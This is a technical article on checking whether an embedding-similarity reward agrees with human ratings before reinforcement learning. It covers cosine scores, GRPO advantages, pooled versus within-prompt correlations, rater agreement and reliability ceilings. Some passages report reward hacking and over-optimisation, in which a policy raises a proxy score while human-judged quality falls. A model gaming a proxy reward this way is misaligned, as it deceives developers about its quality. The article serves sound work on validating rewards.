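# Checking an embedding-similarity reward against human ratings before reinforcement learning

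## How an embedding-similarity reward works and what a check of it measures

An embedding-similarity reward automatically scores a language model's output by comparing it with a reference, a text that someone has accepted as a good answer to the same prompt. The score is high when a neural network represents the two texts in nearly the same way. Developers use such scores in reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored higher.

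Developers use embedding similarity as a reward because training needs scores for many thousands of outputs. Human raters are slow and expensive, while a small network can compare two texts in a fraction of a second. But developers want text that people judge to be good, and similarity to a reference is only a proxy reward for that judgement. A validation study tests the proxy before training starts. People rate a sample of outputs, and the developer computes the automatic score for the same outputs and measures how well the two agree. The result depends heavily on which outputs the developer compares with each other, and a common way of computing it can show high agreement for a reward that would make the model worse.

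### From a text to a cosine

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network assigns to a text. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) describes a widely used way to produce one. A network called BERT splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a vector for each, and the method averages these into one vector of fixed length. Plain BERT averages work badly. On seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, they reached a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, below the 0.61 of an older method that averages fixed word vectors. Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs, labeled for whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the correlation rose to 0.75.

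Raters in those tests judged how similar two sentences were, not whether one was a good answer to a question, so a strong result there does not show whether the embedding can serve as a reward.

The usual comparison between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), the numerator is 4 and each length is √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Doubling every entry of v leaves the cosine at 0.8, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. The possible range is −1 to 1, but cosines between real texts of one kind tend to be near the top of it. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to Italian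 medical-school entrance questions. They found that cosines between explanations were generally so high that they subtracted a baseline, the cosine between the model's output and an average explanation.

BERTScore skips the averaging and compares texts token by token. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, match each token of the reference with whichever token of the output has the highest cosine with it, and the mean of these best matches is recall. Matching in the other direction, from each output token to the reference, gives precision. The usual final score is their harmonic mean:

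F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BERTScore was designed to credit paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU, an older score that counts shared word sequences, ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so its designers offer a rescaled version, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of random sentence pairs. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking. Within months, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) used BERTScore's F1 as the reward for training a model that summarises news.

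Sentence-embedding similarity and BERTScore can score the same pair of texts differently, because a sentence embedding compresses each text into a single vector while BERTScore keeps a vector for every token. A validation result for one therefore does not apply to the other.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as a replacement for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average score of several outputs for the same prompt. With a cosine reward, these scores are cosine similarities between embeddings.

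1. The policy writes a group of outputs for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt; Pappone and colleagues used 6.
2. The embedding network turns each output into a vector. The cosine between that vector and the reference's vector is the output's reward, rᵢ.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward from each rᵢ.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
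5. The update raises the probabilities of the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers them in outputs with a negative one. Every token in an output shares the same advantage. A limit on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, keep the step small.

Suppose three outputs have cosines of 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90. The mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation about 0.016, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The update makes the third output more likely and the first less likely, although 0.86 looks like a high score. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) states that falling below the group's mean is enough to reduce an output's likelihood.

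This calculation keeps only the differences between rewards within a group. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) notes that a group contributes no signal if all its outputs earn the same reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reshape the cosine before using it, setting every value below a threshold to zero and stretching the rest over the range from 0 to 1. A group that lies wholly below the threshold therefore gives the policy no information about similarity. The stretching cancels out in step 4 if the cosine is the only reward, but it has an effect when the developer adds other rewards, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues do with a check that the output stays in Tibetan.

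Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between rewards, which seems especially awkward for cosines. Outputs scoring 0.879, 0.880 and 0.881 receive practically the same advantages as outputs scoring 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which dealt with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, identified this as a bias towards questions whose rewards barely vary and proposed leaving the division out. With a cosine, a gap of 0.001 may reflect only a choice between two synonyms, but the division can make it affect training as much as a gap of 0.02.

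### Why the score is a proxy

None of the five steps uses human judgement. The cosine measures how close a response is to one accepted answer, and what counts as close depends on how the embedding network was trained. The score may be low for a good answer that approaches the task differently from the reference, and high for a poor one written in the reference's style. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) used a larger model's outputs as references for a smaller one, and concedes that generic or templated responses could earn a high similarity without meeting the task's requirements.

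Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, and reinforcement learning optimises the reward persistently. A mismatch between the reward and human judgement that affects few outputs at the start can affect most of them later, because the update makes those outputs more common. A validation study is meant to make over-optimisation less likely, meaning that the reward keeps rising while human-judged quality falls.

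### Four measures of agreement

Each human rating usually combines the scores of several raters, whose agreement with one another also needs checking. Once each output has a cosine similarity and a human rating, researchers commonly use four statistics to compare the two.

- Pearson's r is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations; it reaches 1 or −1 only if the points lie on a straight line.
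- Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so that only the order of the scores counts.
- Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of outputs that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. A variant, tau-b, corrects for ties.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the proxy orders as the raters do. Guessing gives 50%. Some studies leave tied pairs out, others count them as half right.

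The choice among these coefficients usually matters less than the choice of which outputs to compare. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, criticize some studies for not making the grouping clear. They consider several systems that answer the same set of prompts. A pooled correlation is a single coefficient computed over all outputs, regardless of prompt. A within-prompt correlation is computed separately among the outputs for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all prompts, then correlates those averages across systems. Machine translation researchers call the pooled version "no-grouping" and the within-prompt version "group-by-item", following conventions set out in *Ties Matter* (2023).

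### A high correlation for a harmful reward

For example, suppose two prompts have three outputs each, and humans rate every output on a scale from 1 to 5. For prompt A, the cosines are 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90, and the ratings are 5, 4 and 3. For prompt B, the cosines are 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50, and the ratings are 3, 2 and 1.

| Measure | Pooled over six outputs | Within each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.72 | −1 |
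| Spearman's rho | 0.41 | −1 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.14 | −1 |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties left out | 57% (8 of 14 pairs) | 0% (0 of 3 pairs) |

For both prompts, the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, in the order listed. Training would make the best answer to each prompt less likely, while making the answer rated 3 more likely for prompt A and the answer rated 1 more likely for prompt B. A developer who saw only the pooled r of 0.72 might well go ahead with training.

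The pooled correlation is high because prompt A has both higher cosines and higher ratings than prompt B. Prompt A may have one standard answer, which the model knows and which resembles the reference however it is worded, while B may be open-ended and hard. The covariance splits exactly into a between-prompt part, which contributes +1.20 to the sum of products in the numerator of r, and a within-prompt part, which contributes −0.08. GRPO removes the between-prompt part when it subtracts the group mean.

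The pooled r can change greatly without affecting training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores leaves every comparison within that prompt unchanged. Subtracting 0.40 from each of prompt A's cosines gives both prompts scores of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50, and lowers the pooled r from 0.72 to −0.63. The advantages stay the same, so the training does too.

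This gap also occurs in real data, though it is rarely so extreme. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had the language model GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 when pooled across prompts, but 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's mean. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores lay between prompts. Choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Some of that loss came from ties, because GPT-5 used only about twenty distinct scores. Pairwise agreement was 67.6% with ties left out and 55.2% with unresolved ties counted as half. Cosine similarities seldom tie, so this part of the loss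 should be smaller for an embedding reward. Landesberg studied selection among finished answers and did not train a model, but selection and training both depend on score differences within prompts.

Pooling can also hide a relationship or reverse it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how far a model's answers satisfied a grading checklist with how many errors they contained, at several points in training. The pooled correlation was negative, as one would hope, but only because hard prompts led to both lower checklist scores and more errors. Once each prompt's mean was subtracted, the correlation was positive, so for a given prompt, higher checklist scores went with more errors. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found another source of distortion in one collection of rated answers, where between 34% and 64% of the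 variation in six reward models' scores was between prompts, while the human ratings varied very little between prompts. A pooled correlation there would tend to understate how well the scores rank answers to a single prompt.

Pooling outputs across prompts helps when the budget for ratings is limited, because a coefficient from three or four outputs to a single prompt is very noisy and the average settles only over many prompts. Gao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient on six data sets and 32 automatic metrics, and pooled Pearson's r was the best at telling two metrics apart and gave the most stable rankings. But their tests concern how sharply a statistic separates metrics, and a pooled coefficient can do this well while reflecting differences in reward level between prompts, which GRPO discards. Those differences do matter when filtering a data set across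 prompts. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, the model with the best within-prompt accuracy selected a worse set of answers than a rival.

System-level correlations are even further removed from the training step, where all the outputs come from one system. They can also overstate how well a metric works. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports correlations as high as 0.9 between automatic metrics and human judgement across a large set of translation systems, some of them poor, but negative correlations in some cases when only the four best systems were kept. Telling good outputs from bad ones is easier than ranking outputs that are nearly equal, and those that one policy samples for one prompt often are. A validation study for GRPO therefore needs several rated outputs per prompt, preferably from the model about to be trained. The within-prompt correlation cannot be computed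 with only one rated output per prompt, however many prompts there are.

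## Collecting human ratings, measuring agreement and settling disputes

To build the rated set, the developer has the starting model write several answers to each prompt, using the prompts and sampling settings planned for training. Four answers to each of 50 prompts give 300 pairs of answers that share a prompt.

A random sample of outputs reproduces the differences that the first training steps will act on, but it seldom includes the best and worst outputs the model can write. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, sampled by score instead. Their system writes short analytical reports on a data set, and they wanted a language-model judge that would rank the reports as experts do. For each of two data sets, they took five of about 1,500 reports: those with the lowest and highest judge scores and three at the quartiles between. Four people experienced in data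 science then compared the five in pairs. Five reports chosen this way cover the judge's whole range of scores, but they are also further apart than five random ones would be, which makes agreement easier. Even so, the judge they chose reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.55 on one data set, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across the four annotators. A developer testing a cosine-similarity reward can use both kinds of sample if they analyse them separately, using the random sample to estimate the correlation and the top-scoring outputs to see what training will push the policy towards.

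Raters should not see the cosine or know which model or training stage produced an output. A rater who sees a score of 0.95 may look for reasons to like the answer, and the study would then partly measure trust in the score. Raters who see the reference answer used to compute the cosine may rate how closely each output resembles it, which the cosine already measures. They can work without the reference unless they need it to check facts, in which case the instructions should state that a good answer may look quite different from it.

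Each point on the rating scale needs an anchor, a written description of what earns it. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer and rate the successful runs for efficiency. A run scored 1 if its path was close to an expert's, 0.5 if the agent found the right path with visible detours, such as opening a wrong menu first, and 0 if it was mostly trial and error. They also settled a predictable dispute in advance by ruling that an agent failed the task if it gave a correct answer without checking it on the computer. Researchers studying text answers might have to decide whether a fluent answer with one false statement can score above 2.

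In a calibration round, raters score a small batch separately and compare their ratings, and the developer rewrites any anchors that they interpreted differently. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, asks for identical written instructions and for training that others could repeat elsewhere. The developer therefore has to add anything the raters agree on in conversation to the written instructions and leave the calibration batch out of the agreement figures. After this round, the raters work alone.

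### Three coefficients for the same ratings

Two raters who each call 90% of outputs acceptable, entirely at random, will agree on 82% of them. Agreement coefficients correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of outputs that both raters put in the same category, and p_e is the share to expect if each rater used the categories as often as before but at random.

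Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between two ratings of the same output. D_e is the average difference between any two ratings in the whole set, regardless of output. For unordered categories, the difference is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For a numerical scale, it is usually the squared distance between them. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommended alpha as a common standard, largely because it allows any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings.

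The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from an analysis of variance. The mean square between outputs, MSB, reflects how far apart the outputs' average ratings lie, and the mean square within outputs, MSW, reflects how much raters differ over the same output. With k raters per output,

ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

ICC(1,k) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

*SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on brain-based representations of meaning, explains ICC(1,1) as the expected correlation between two single raters, and ICC(1,k) as the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k raters.

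Suppose two raters score five outputs from 1 to 5.

| Output | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

The two raters give the same rating to three of the five outputs, so p_o is 0.6. Their rating frequencies give a p_e of 0.2, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.50. For alpha, the squared differences within outputs are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, so D_o is 0.4. The average squared difference over all 45 pairs of ratings is 3.91, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/3.91, or 0.90. The mean squares are 4.15 between outputs and 0.20 within outputs, which gives an ICC(1,1) of 0.91 and an ICC(1,2) of 0.95.

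Kappa is so much lower because it penalizes ratings of 5 and 4 as heavily as ratings of 5 and 1. It suits pass-or-fail labels, but for a graded scale a developer should use alpha with squared distances, the ICC, or a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight.

Alpha and the ICC also depend on how much the outputs differ. Suppose A and B answer one prompt, while C, D and E answer another. With the same ratings, alpha is 0 for A and B alone, 0.71 for the other three, and 0.90 for all five together. Pooling the prompts raises alpha because D_e then includes the large gap in quality between them, while D_o is still an average of the same small disagreements. GRPO discards that gap, as it does the between-prompt part of a pooled correlation. A developer should therefore also compute agreement within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's mean rating, and should expect a lower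 figure.

### What 0.667 and 0.80 rest on

Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. Many fields have adopted these values, often for kappa as well. The values have a modest basis, which is a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to reach statistical significance if the coding had a reliability below 0.8.

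Noise in either variable lowers the observed correlation. If both variables have a reliability of 0.667, the observed correlation is about two thirds of the true one. In a validation study for an embedding reward, only the human ratings are noisy, because the same text always gets the same cosine. The observed correlation is then the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, or 82% of the true value at a reliability of 0.667. Averaging ratings from more raters reduces this loss. An alpha of 0.6 between single raters is therefore no reason to abandon the study.

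Agreement between individual raters judging the quality of model outputs is often far below 0.80. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) computed alpha among human raters for 20 data sets. It was 0.60 for ratings of news summaries, 0.37 for the quality of prompts, 0.28 for preferences between chatbot answers and 0.01 for preferences between synthetic voices. Most of their data sets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2, the minimum they recommend before testing whether a model can replace a human rater.

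Ratings can also be biased when the agreement coefficient is above 0.80. Random slips lower a correlation without favoring any kind of output, but a rater who marks down every long answer changes which answers score highest. The developer should look for patterns in the disagreements, such as by comparing each rater's average for long and short outputs. A bias that all the raters share won't show up as disagreement. High agreement shows that other people following the same instructions would probably give similar ratings. Krippendorff treats that as weaker evidence than a comparison with a trusted standard, but such a standard rarely exists.

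### The ceiling that rater noise sets

Think of each rating as the output's true quality plus an independent error. The reliability of a single rater, r, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true quality. Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k and leaves the rest alone, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the mean:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

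If r is 0.4, r_k for five raters is 2/2.6, or 0.77. Even a score that matched true quality exactly would have an expected correlation of only √r_k, or 0.88, with the raters' mean, because averaging leaves some error in the mean. With one rater, the expected correlation would be √0.4, or 0.63.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of their mean | Ceiling for a perfect score | Correlation of one further rater with that mean |
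|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The last column, the square root of r × r_k, is the correlation expected between one more average human rater and the mean of the k raters. People often confuse it with the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used 80 raters to judge learners' spoken fluency. A perfect automated score could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with their mean, while a single trained rater reached about 0.6. A cosine that correlated at 0.60 with the mean of the five raters in the table would do slightly better than an average sixth rater but fall well short of the 0.88 ceiling.

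Agreement between two single raters is lower still, and some researchers have used it as the most that an automatic score could achieve. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that this underestimates the real ceiling, and that the gap grows as the raters become noisier. Papers also disagree on how to derive the ceiling from the ICC. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses ICC(1,k) as the upper bound for an ideal model, while *SCRIBE* uses its square root. The square root is right for a score without error of its own, because only the human ratings are noisy. With the five raters above, the two bounds differ by 0.11.

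When single ratings are very unreliable, what a study can find depends heavily on how many people rate each item. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138. The estimated ceiling on correlation with the ratings was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The automatic score's correlation of 0.262 is about 72% of the ceiling for one rating but only 30% of the ceiling for twenty.

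The simple formula assumes that the ratings of every output contain the same amount of error, but raters may well agree on a terrible answer and disagree about a mediocre one. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives an estimate of the ceiling that lets the error vary between items. The square of this estimate predicts the correlation between the original ratings and those from a repeat of the whole exercise, so a developer who can repeat the exercise can check it. Another way to estimate reliability is to split the raters at random into two halves, correlate the halves' mean ratings, and apply the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the full panel's reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does this over many random splits. Where the model's score is noisy too, it lowers the ceiling further, to the square root of the product of the ratings'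 reliability and the score's. A cosine from a fixed embedding network has a reliability of 1, but a language-model judge's reliability can be lower. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judges on the same recordings with random sampling switched on, 6% to 9% of verdicts flipped.

The correlation ceiling is lower within prompts than in pooled data. Suppose quality has a variance of 0.4 within prompts and 0.5 between prompts, and rater error has a variance of 0.6. A single rater's pooled reliability is then 0.9/1.5, or 0.6, and the pooled ceiling is the square root of that, 0.77. Within prompts, the reliability is 0.4/1.0, or 0.4, and the ceiling is 0.63. A developer who compares a within-prompt correlation with the pooled ceiling will therefore underrate the cosine.

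### Turning several ratings into one

The study needs a single human score for each output to compare with its cosine similarity. Averaging is the usual choice for graded ratings, and it keeps the most information. If three raters give one answer 4, 4 and 1 and another 4, 4 and 5, a majority vote scores both answers 4 and the pair drops out as a tie, while averaging separates them at 3.0 and 4.3. A majority vote makes more sense for pass-or-fail labels, although the share of raters who passed an output still carries more information than the majority label.

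Calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree saves money. With pass-or-fail labels, this gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. If the first two raters agree on five outputs in six, the developer pays for about 2.2 ratings per output instead of 3. On a graded scale, this method complicates measuring agreement, because the standard ICC assumes every output has the same number of ratings, and disputed outputs have more. *SCRIBE* had between 8 and 20 ratings per item and used random subsets of 8 to compute the ICC.

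None of these rules distinguishes a careless rating from a perceptive one. The lone 1 in the example may be a slip, or it may come from the only rater who noticed that the answer recommends a drug at ten times the safe dose. A discussion among the raters can show which it is, and so can an expert who reads their reasons. Both are slow, and in a discussion the more senior or more stubborn person may win even when they are wrong.

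Sun and colleagues combined these methods in a way that a validation study could copy on a smaller scale. They had 1,128 recordings to label as success or failure, some of them a hundred steps long. Their six annotators were computer science graduate students who had first used the applications themselves. Three of them labeled each recording independently and wrote down their reasons. Unanimous verdicts stood. The other 282 recordings went to two experienced researchers, who examined each one together with the written reasons and decided by deliberation, without counting the original votes. They discarded 109 recordings that had quality problems and kept 1,019. A later recheck of 373 difficult recordings still found 18 with the wrong label. All of this work took about 800 hours, or about 43 minutes of human time per recording. Rating a paragraph of text takes far less time, but the share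 of recordings that needed a second stage, a quarter, is useful for planning.

Dropping all disputed outputs would make the proxy look more accurate than it is. Sun and colleagues built a harder subset, mostly from recordings on which the annotators had disagreed. The best automatic judge's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the full set to 69.7% on this subset, and every judge lost at least 20 points. Part of the drop came from a deliberately higher share of failures, which most judges tended to accept as successes. But a policy in training will keep producing outputs that people find hard to judge, and a developer who checks the cosine only on easy outputs won't know how well it scores the hard ones.

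### Why agreement comes before adjudication

The developer should save the independent ratings and compute agreement from them before resolving disputes, because adjudication leaves only one label per output, with nothing to compare it to. If raters revise their scores after talking, their errors are no longer independent, and the coefficient rises even though the instructions alone would produce no more agreement than before. Krippendorff warns that letting coders discuss the instructions, or settle doubts by consensus, yields "deceptively higher" agreement. The ceiling is then too high as well, because the Spearman–Brown formula counts errors that raters share as true quality. Measuring the reliability of the adjudicated labels would require a second team to label and adjudicate a sample from scratch.

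Sun and colleagues followed this order. Their figures, 83.3% agreement between pairs of annotators and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, describe the first independent pass. They call the alpha "calibrated", and it cannot be the ordinary coefficient for two categories. Expected disagreement between two categories is at most about 0.5, when they are equally common. With an observed disagreement of 0.167, ordinary alpha can therefore be at most 1 − 0.167/0.5, or about 0.67. This means the 0.797 is not comparable with Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold. The same quick check works for any study that reports both pairwise agreement and alpha for two-way labels.

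It may also be better to leave some disputes unresolved. If half the raters want a blunt answer and half want a gentle one, ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5 average to 3, a score that no rater gave. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different standards. A simulated model that followed the larger group passed their test at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, they suggest running the test separately within each group and requiring a pass in every group that matters. Without group labels, they suggest a stricter version that also fails a model if it makes the ratings more uniform than people's own.

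When groups of raters apply opposed standards, the reward cannot represent both, because the cosine gives each output a single number and training optimizes that number. The individual ratings are still worth keeping so that the developer can correlate the cosine with each group's mean rating separately and see whose preferences it tracks. If raters cannot agree on how to order the answers to a prompt, that prompt adds little to the check, and the instructions or the prompt itself may need rewriting.

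### Comparing the score with one more rater

A correlation between cosine similarity and the raters' mean score is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would have done. Holding out one rater and correlating their scores with the mean of the others provides this baseline. Recent studies have developed this comparison for language models that act as judges. Much of their method carries over to embeddings, but their results are not evidence that cosine similarity would pass.

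*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 language models with GRPO in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and political questions. A language model judge scored how harmful the responses became. To check these scores, the three researchers rated 50 responses from each setting from 1 to 5, without knowing the judge's score, the model or the training step. For each researcher, they compared that person's ratings and the judge's scores with the mean of the other two researchers' ratings.

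| Responses | Alpha, held-out person | Alpha, judge | Spearman's rho, held-out person | Spearman's rho, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Therapy | 0.723 | 0.680 | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| Advice | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.806 | 0.849 |
| Politics | 0.767 | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.849 |

Overall, the judge did about as well as a person. Human alpha was 0.807 for all responses together, higher than in any of the three settings. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that pooling the settings widens the spread of scores, which raises alpha even if the raters are no better, as in the five-output example above. The rows for single settings are a fairer measure of agreement, although they are noisy because each covers only 50 responses.

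In the advice setting, the judge's alpha is poor but its rho is excellent. The judge ranked the responses much as people did but scored them as less harmful, averaging 2.5 against people's 3.3. This offset lowers alpha but doesn't affect rho, which depends only on rank. GRPO also removes any offset that is the same for every output when it subtracts the group mean, so rho is more relevant for a training reward. Rho is also more practical for cosines, because alpha would require them to share a scale with the ratings.

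The judge in the table measured harm after the fact. A different language model supplied the reward during training, and Eshuijs and colleagues checked it only against another language model, with which it agreed poorly. The human ratings therefore support the harm measurements but not the reward, which a validation study before training would have examined.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out comparison into a formal decision. The test needs at least three raters and, in their estimate, 50 to 100 items:

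1. Hold out one rater. For each item, measure how far that rater and the judge each lie from the remaining raters, using the root mean square difference for numerical ratings.
2. Compute the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the held-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share exceeds the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of people. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
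4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

By this measure, the ideal judge gives the raters' mean on a numerical scale and their majority vote on categories. On nine of ten data sets, at least one of six language models passed with at least one prompting method. With plain instructions, no model passed on expert ratings of news summaries or on comparisons of chatbot conversations.

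A cosine of 0.88 can't be compared directly with a rating of 4, so a developer would first have to convert cosines into ratings, for example with a regression fitted on separate outputs. Even then, passing the test would not show that the score orders answers well. On the news summaries, GPT-4o's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with people's, while a small Mistral model's had only 0.12. Yet Mistral was at least as close to the other raters as the held-out rater was on 62% of items, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to lopsided ratings. When most items receive similar ratings, a judge that always gives the typical rating is often close. Used as a GRPO reward, that judge would score every answer the same and give the policy no training signal.

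The test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced studies. Omar and colleagues, who include Calderon, Reichart and Dror, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one of them with the judge's, and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by significantly less than 10%, tested at the 5% level. If human alpha is 0.40, for instance, disagreement is 0.60 and alpha may fall to 0.34. In 201 pairings of a judge with a data set, judges passed 35% of the time with one standard prompt and 47% with the best of several. About 100 items were often enough. Because the allowance grows with human disagreement, a judge that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues require a human alpha of at least 0.2.

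For an embedding reward, the simplest adaptation skips the conversion to ratings. The developer holds out one rater and, among the answers to each prompt, correlates both the cosine and the held-out rater's scores with the mean of the other raters' scores. The developer then averages each correlation over prompts and held-out raters. Both correlations use the same reference and compare answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. In a task with free-text answers, Calderon and colleagues used the average cosine between embeddings to describe how far people agreed, so their test assumed that the embedding was valid.

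## How high a correlation is high enough

A developer deciding whether to train on the cosine can estimate how far off its measured correlation with human ratings could be, and how much training on it should improve the outputs. These estimates are more useful than the fixed cut-off, often 0.50, that many papers apply to the correlation, because nothing in the history of that number connects it with training results.

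### The 0.50 cut-off

Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, trained a vision-language model to judge videos of robots carrying out tasks. On 1,000 test items, the model's Spearman's rho with human ratings was 0.42 when it scored items one at a time and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. Wang and colleagues called 0.50 the conventional threshold for a strong correlation, without giving a source, and pointed out that no other model of the same size crossed it. RoboReward, the earlier model they wanted to improve on, reached 0.38 for single items and 0.49 for pairs.

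The line matches one that the psychologist Jacob Cohen drew for Pearson's r. Under his guidelines, a correlation is small from 0.1, medium from 0.3 and large from 0.5. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* quotes Cohen's restriction that the guidelines are for use "only when no better basis for estimating the index is available". According to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Cohen preferred to compare a result with earlier studies in the same area and offered fixed values as a shortcut. He intended a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye.

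Typical correlations vary by field. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* lists 0.11, 0.19 and 0.29 as small, typical and large correlations in research on personality differences, and 0.12, 0.24 and 0.41 in social psychology. *Proposing Necessary but Not Sufficient Conditions Analysis* reports that the personality benchmarks come from 708 correlations, fewer than 3% of which exceeded 0.50.

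A proxy reward has to stand in for the human rating itself, so it needs a higher correlation than two different things, such as a personality trait and a political orientation, usually have. A correlation of 0.50 would be remarkable between those, but it means that the proxy accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the ratings. If the two scores are jointly normal, the share of pairs that they put in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.50 that is 67%, so the proxy would misorder one pair in three.

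Little evidence links a reward model's correlation with human ratings to training results. Wang and colleagues used their model and RoboReward to guide optimization of a system that generates robot videos, and three annotators compared the results in 68 pairs. The results from their model won about 69% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%. This suggests that the reward model with the higher correlation was also the better one to train on. The comparison covers only two reward models, so it can't show that 0.50 is a meaningful threshold.

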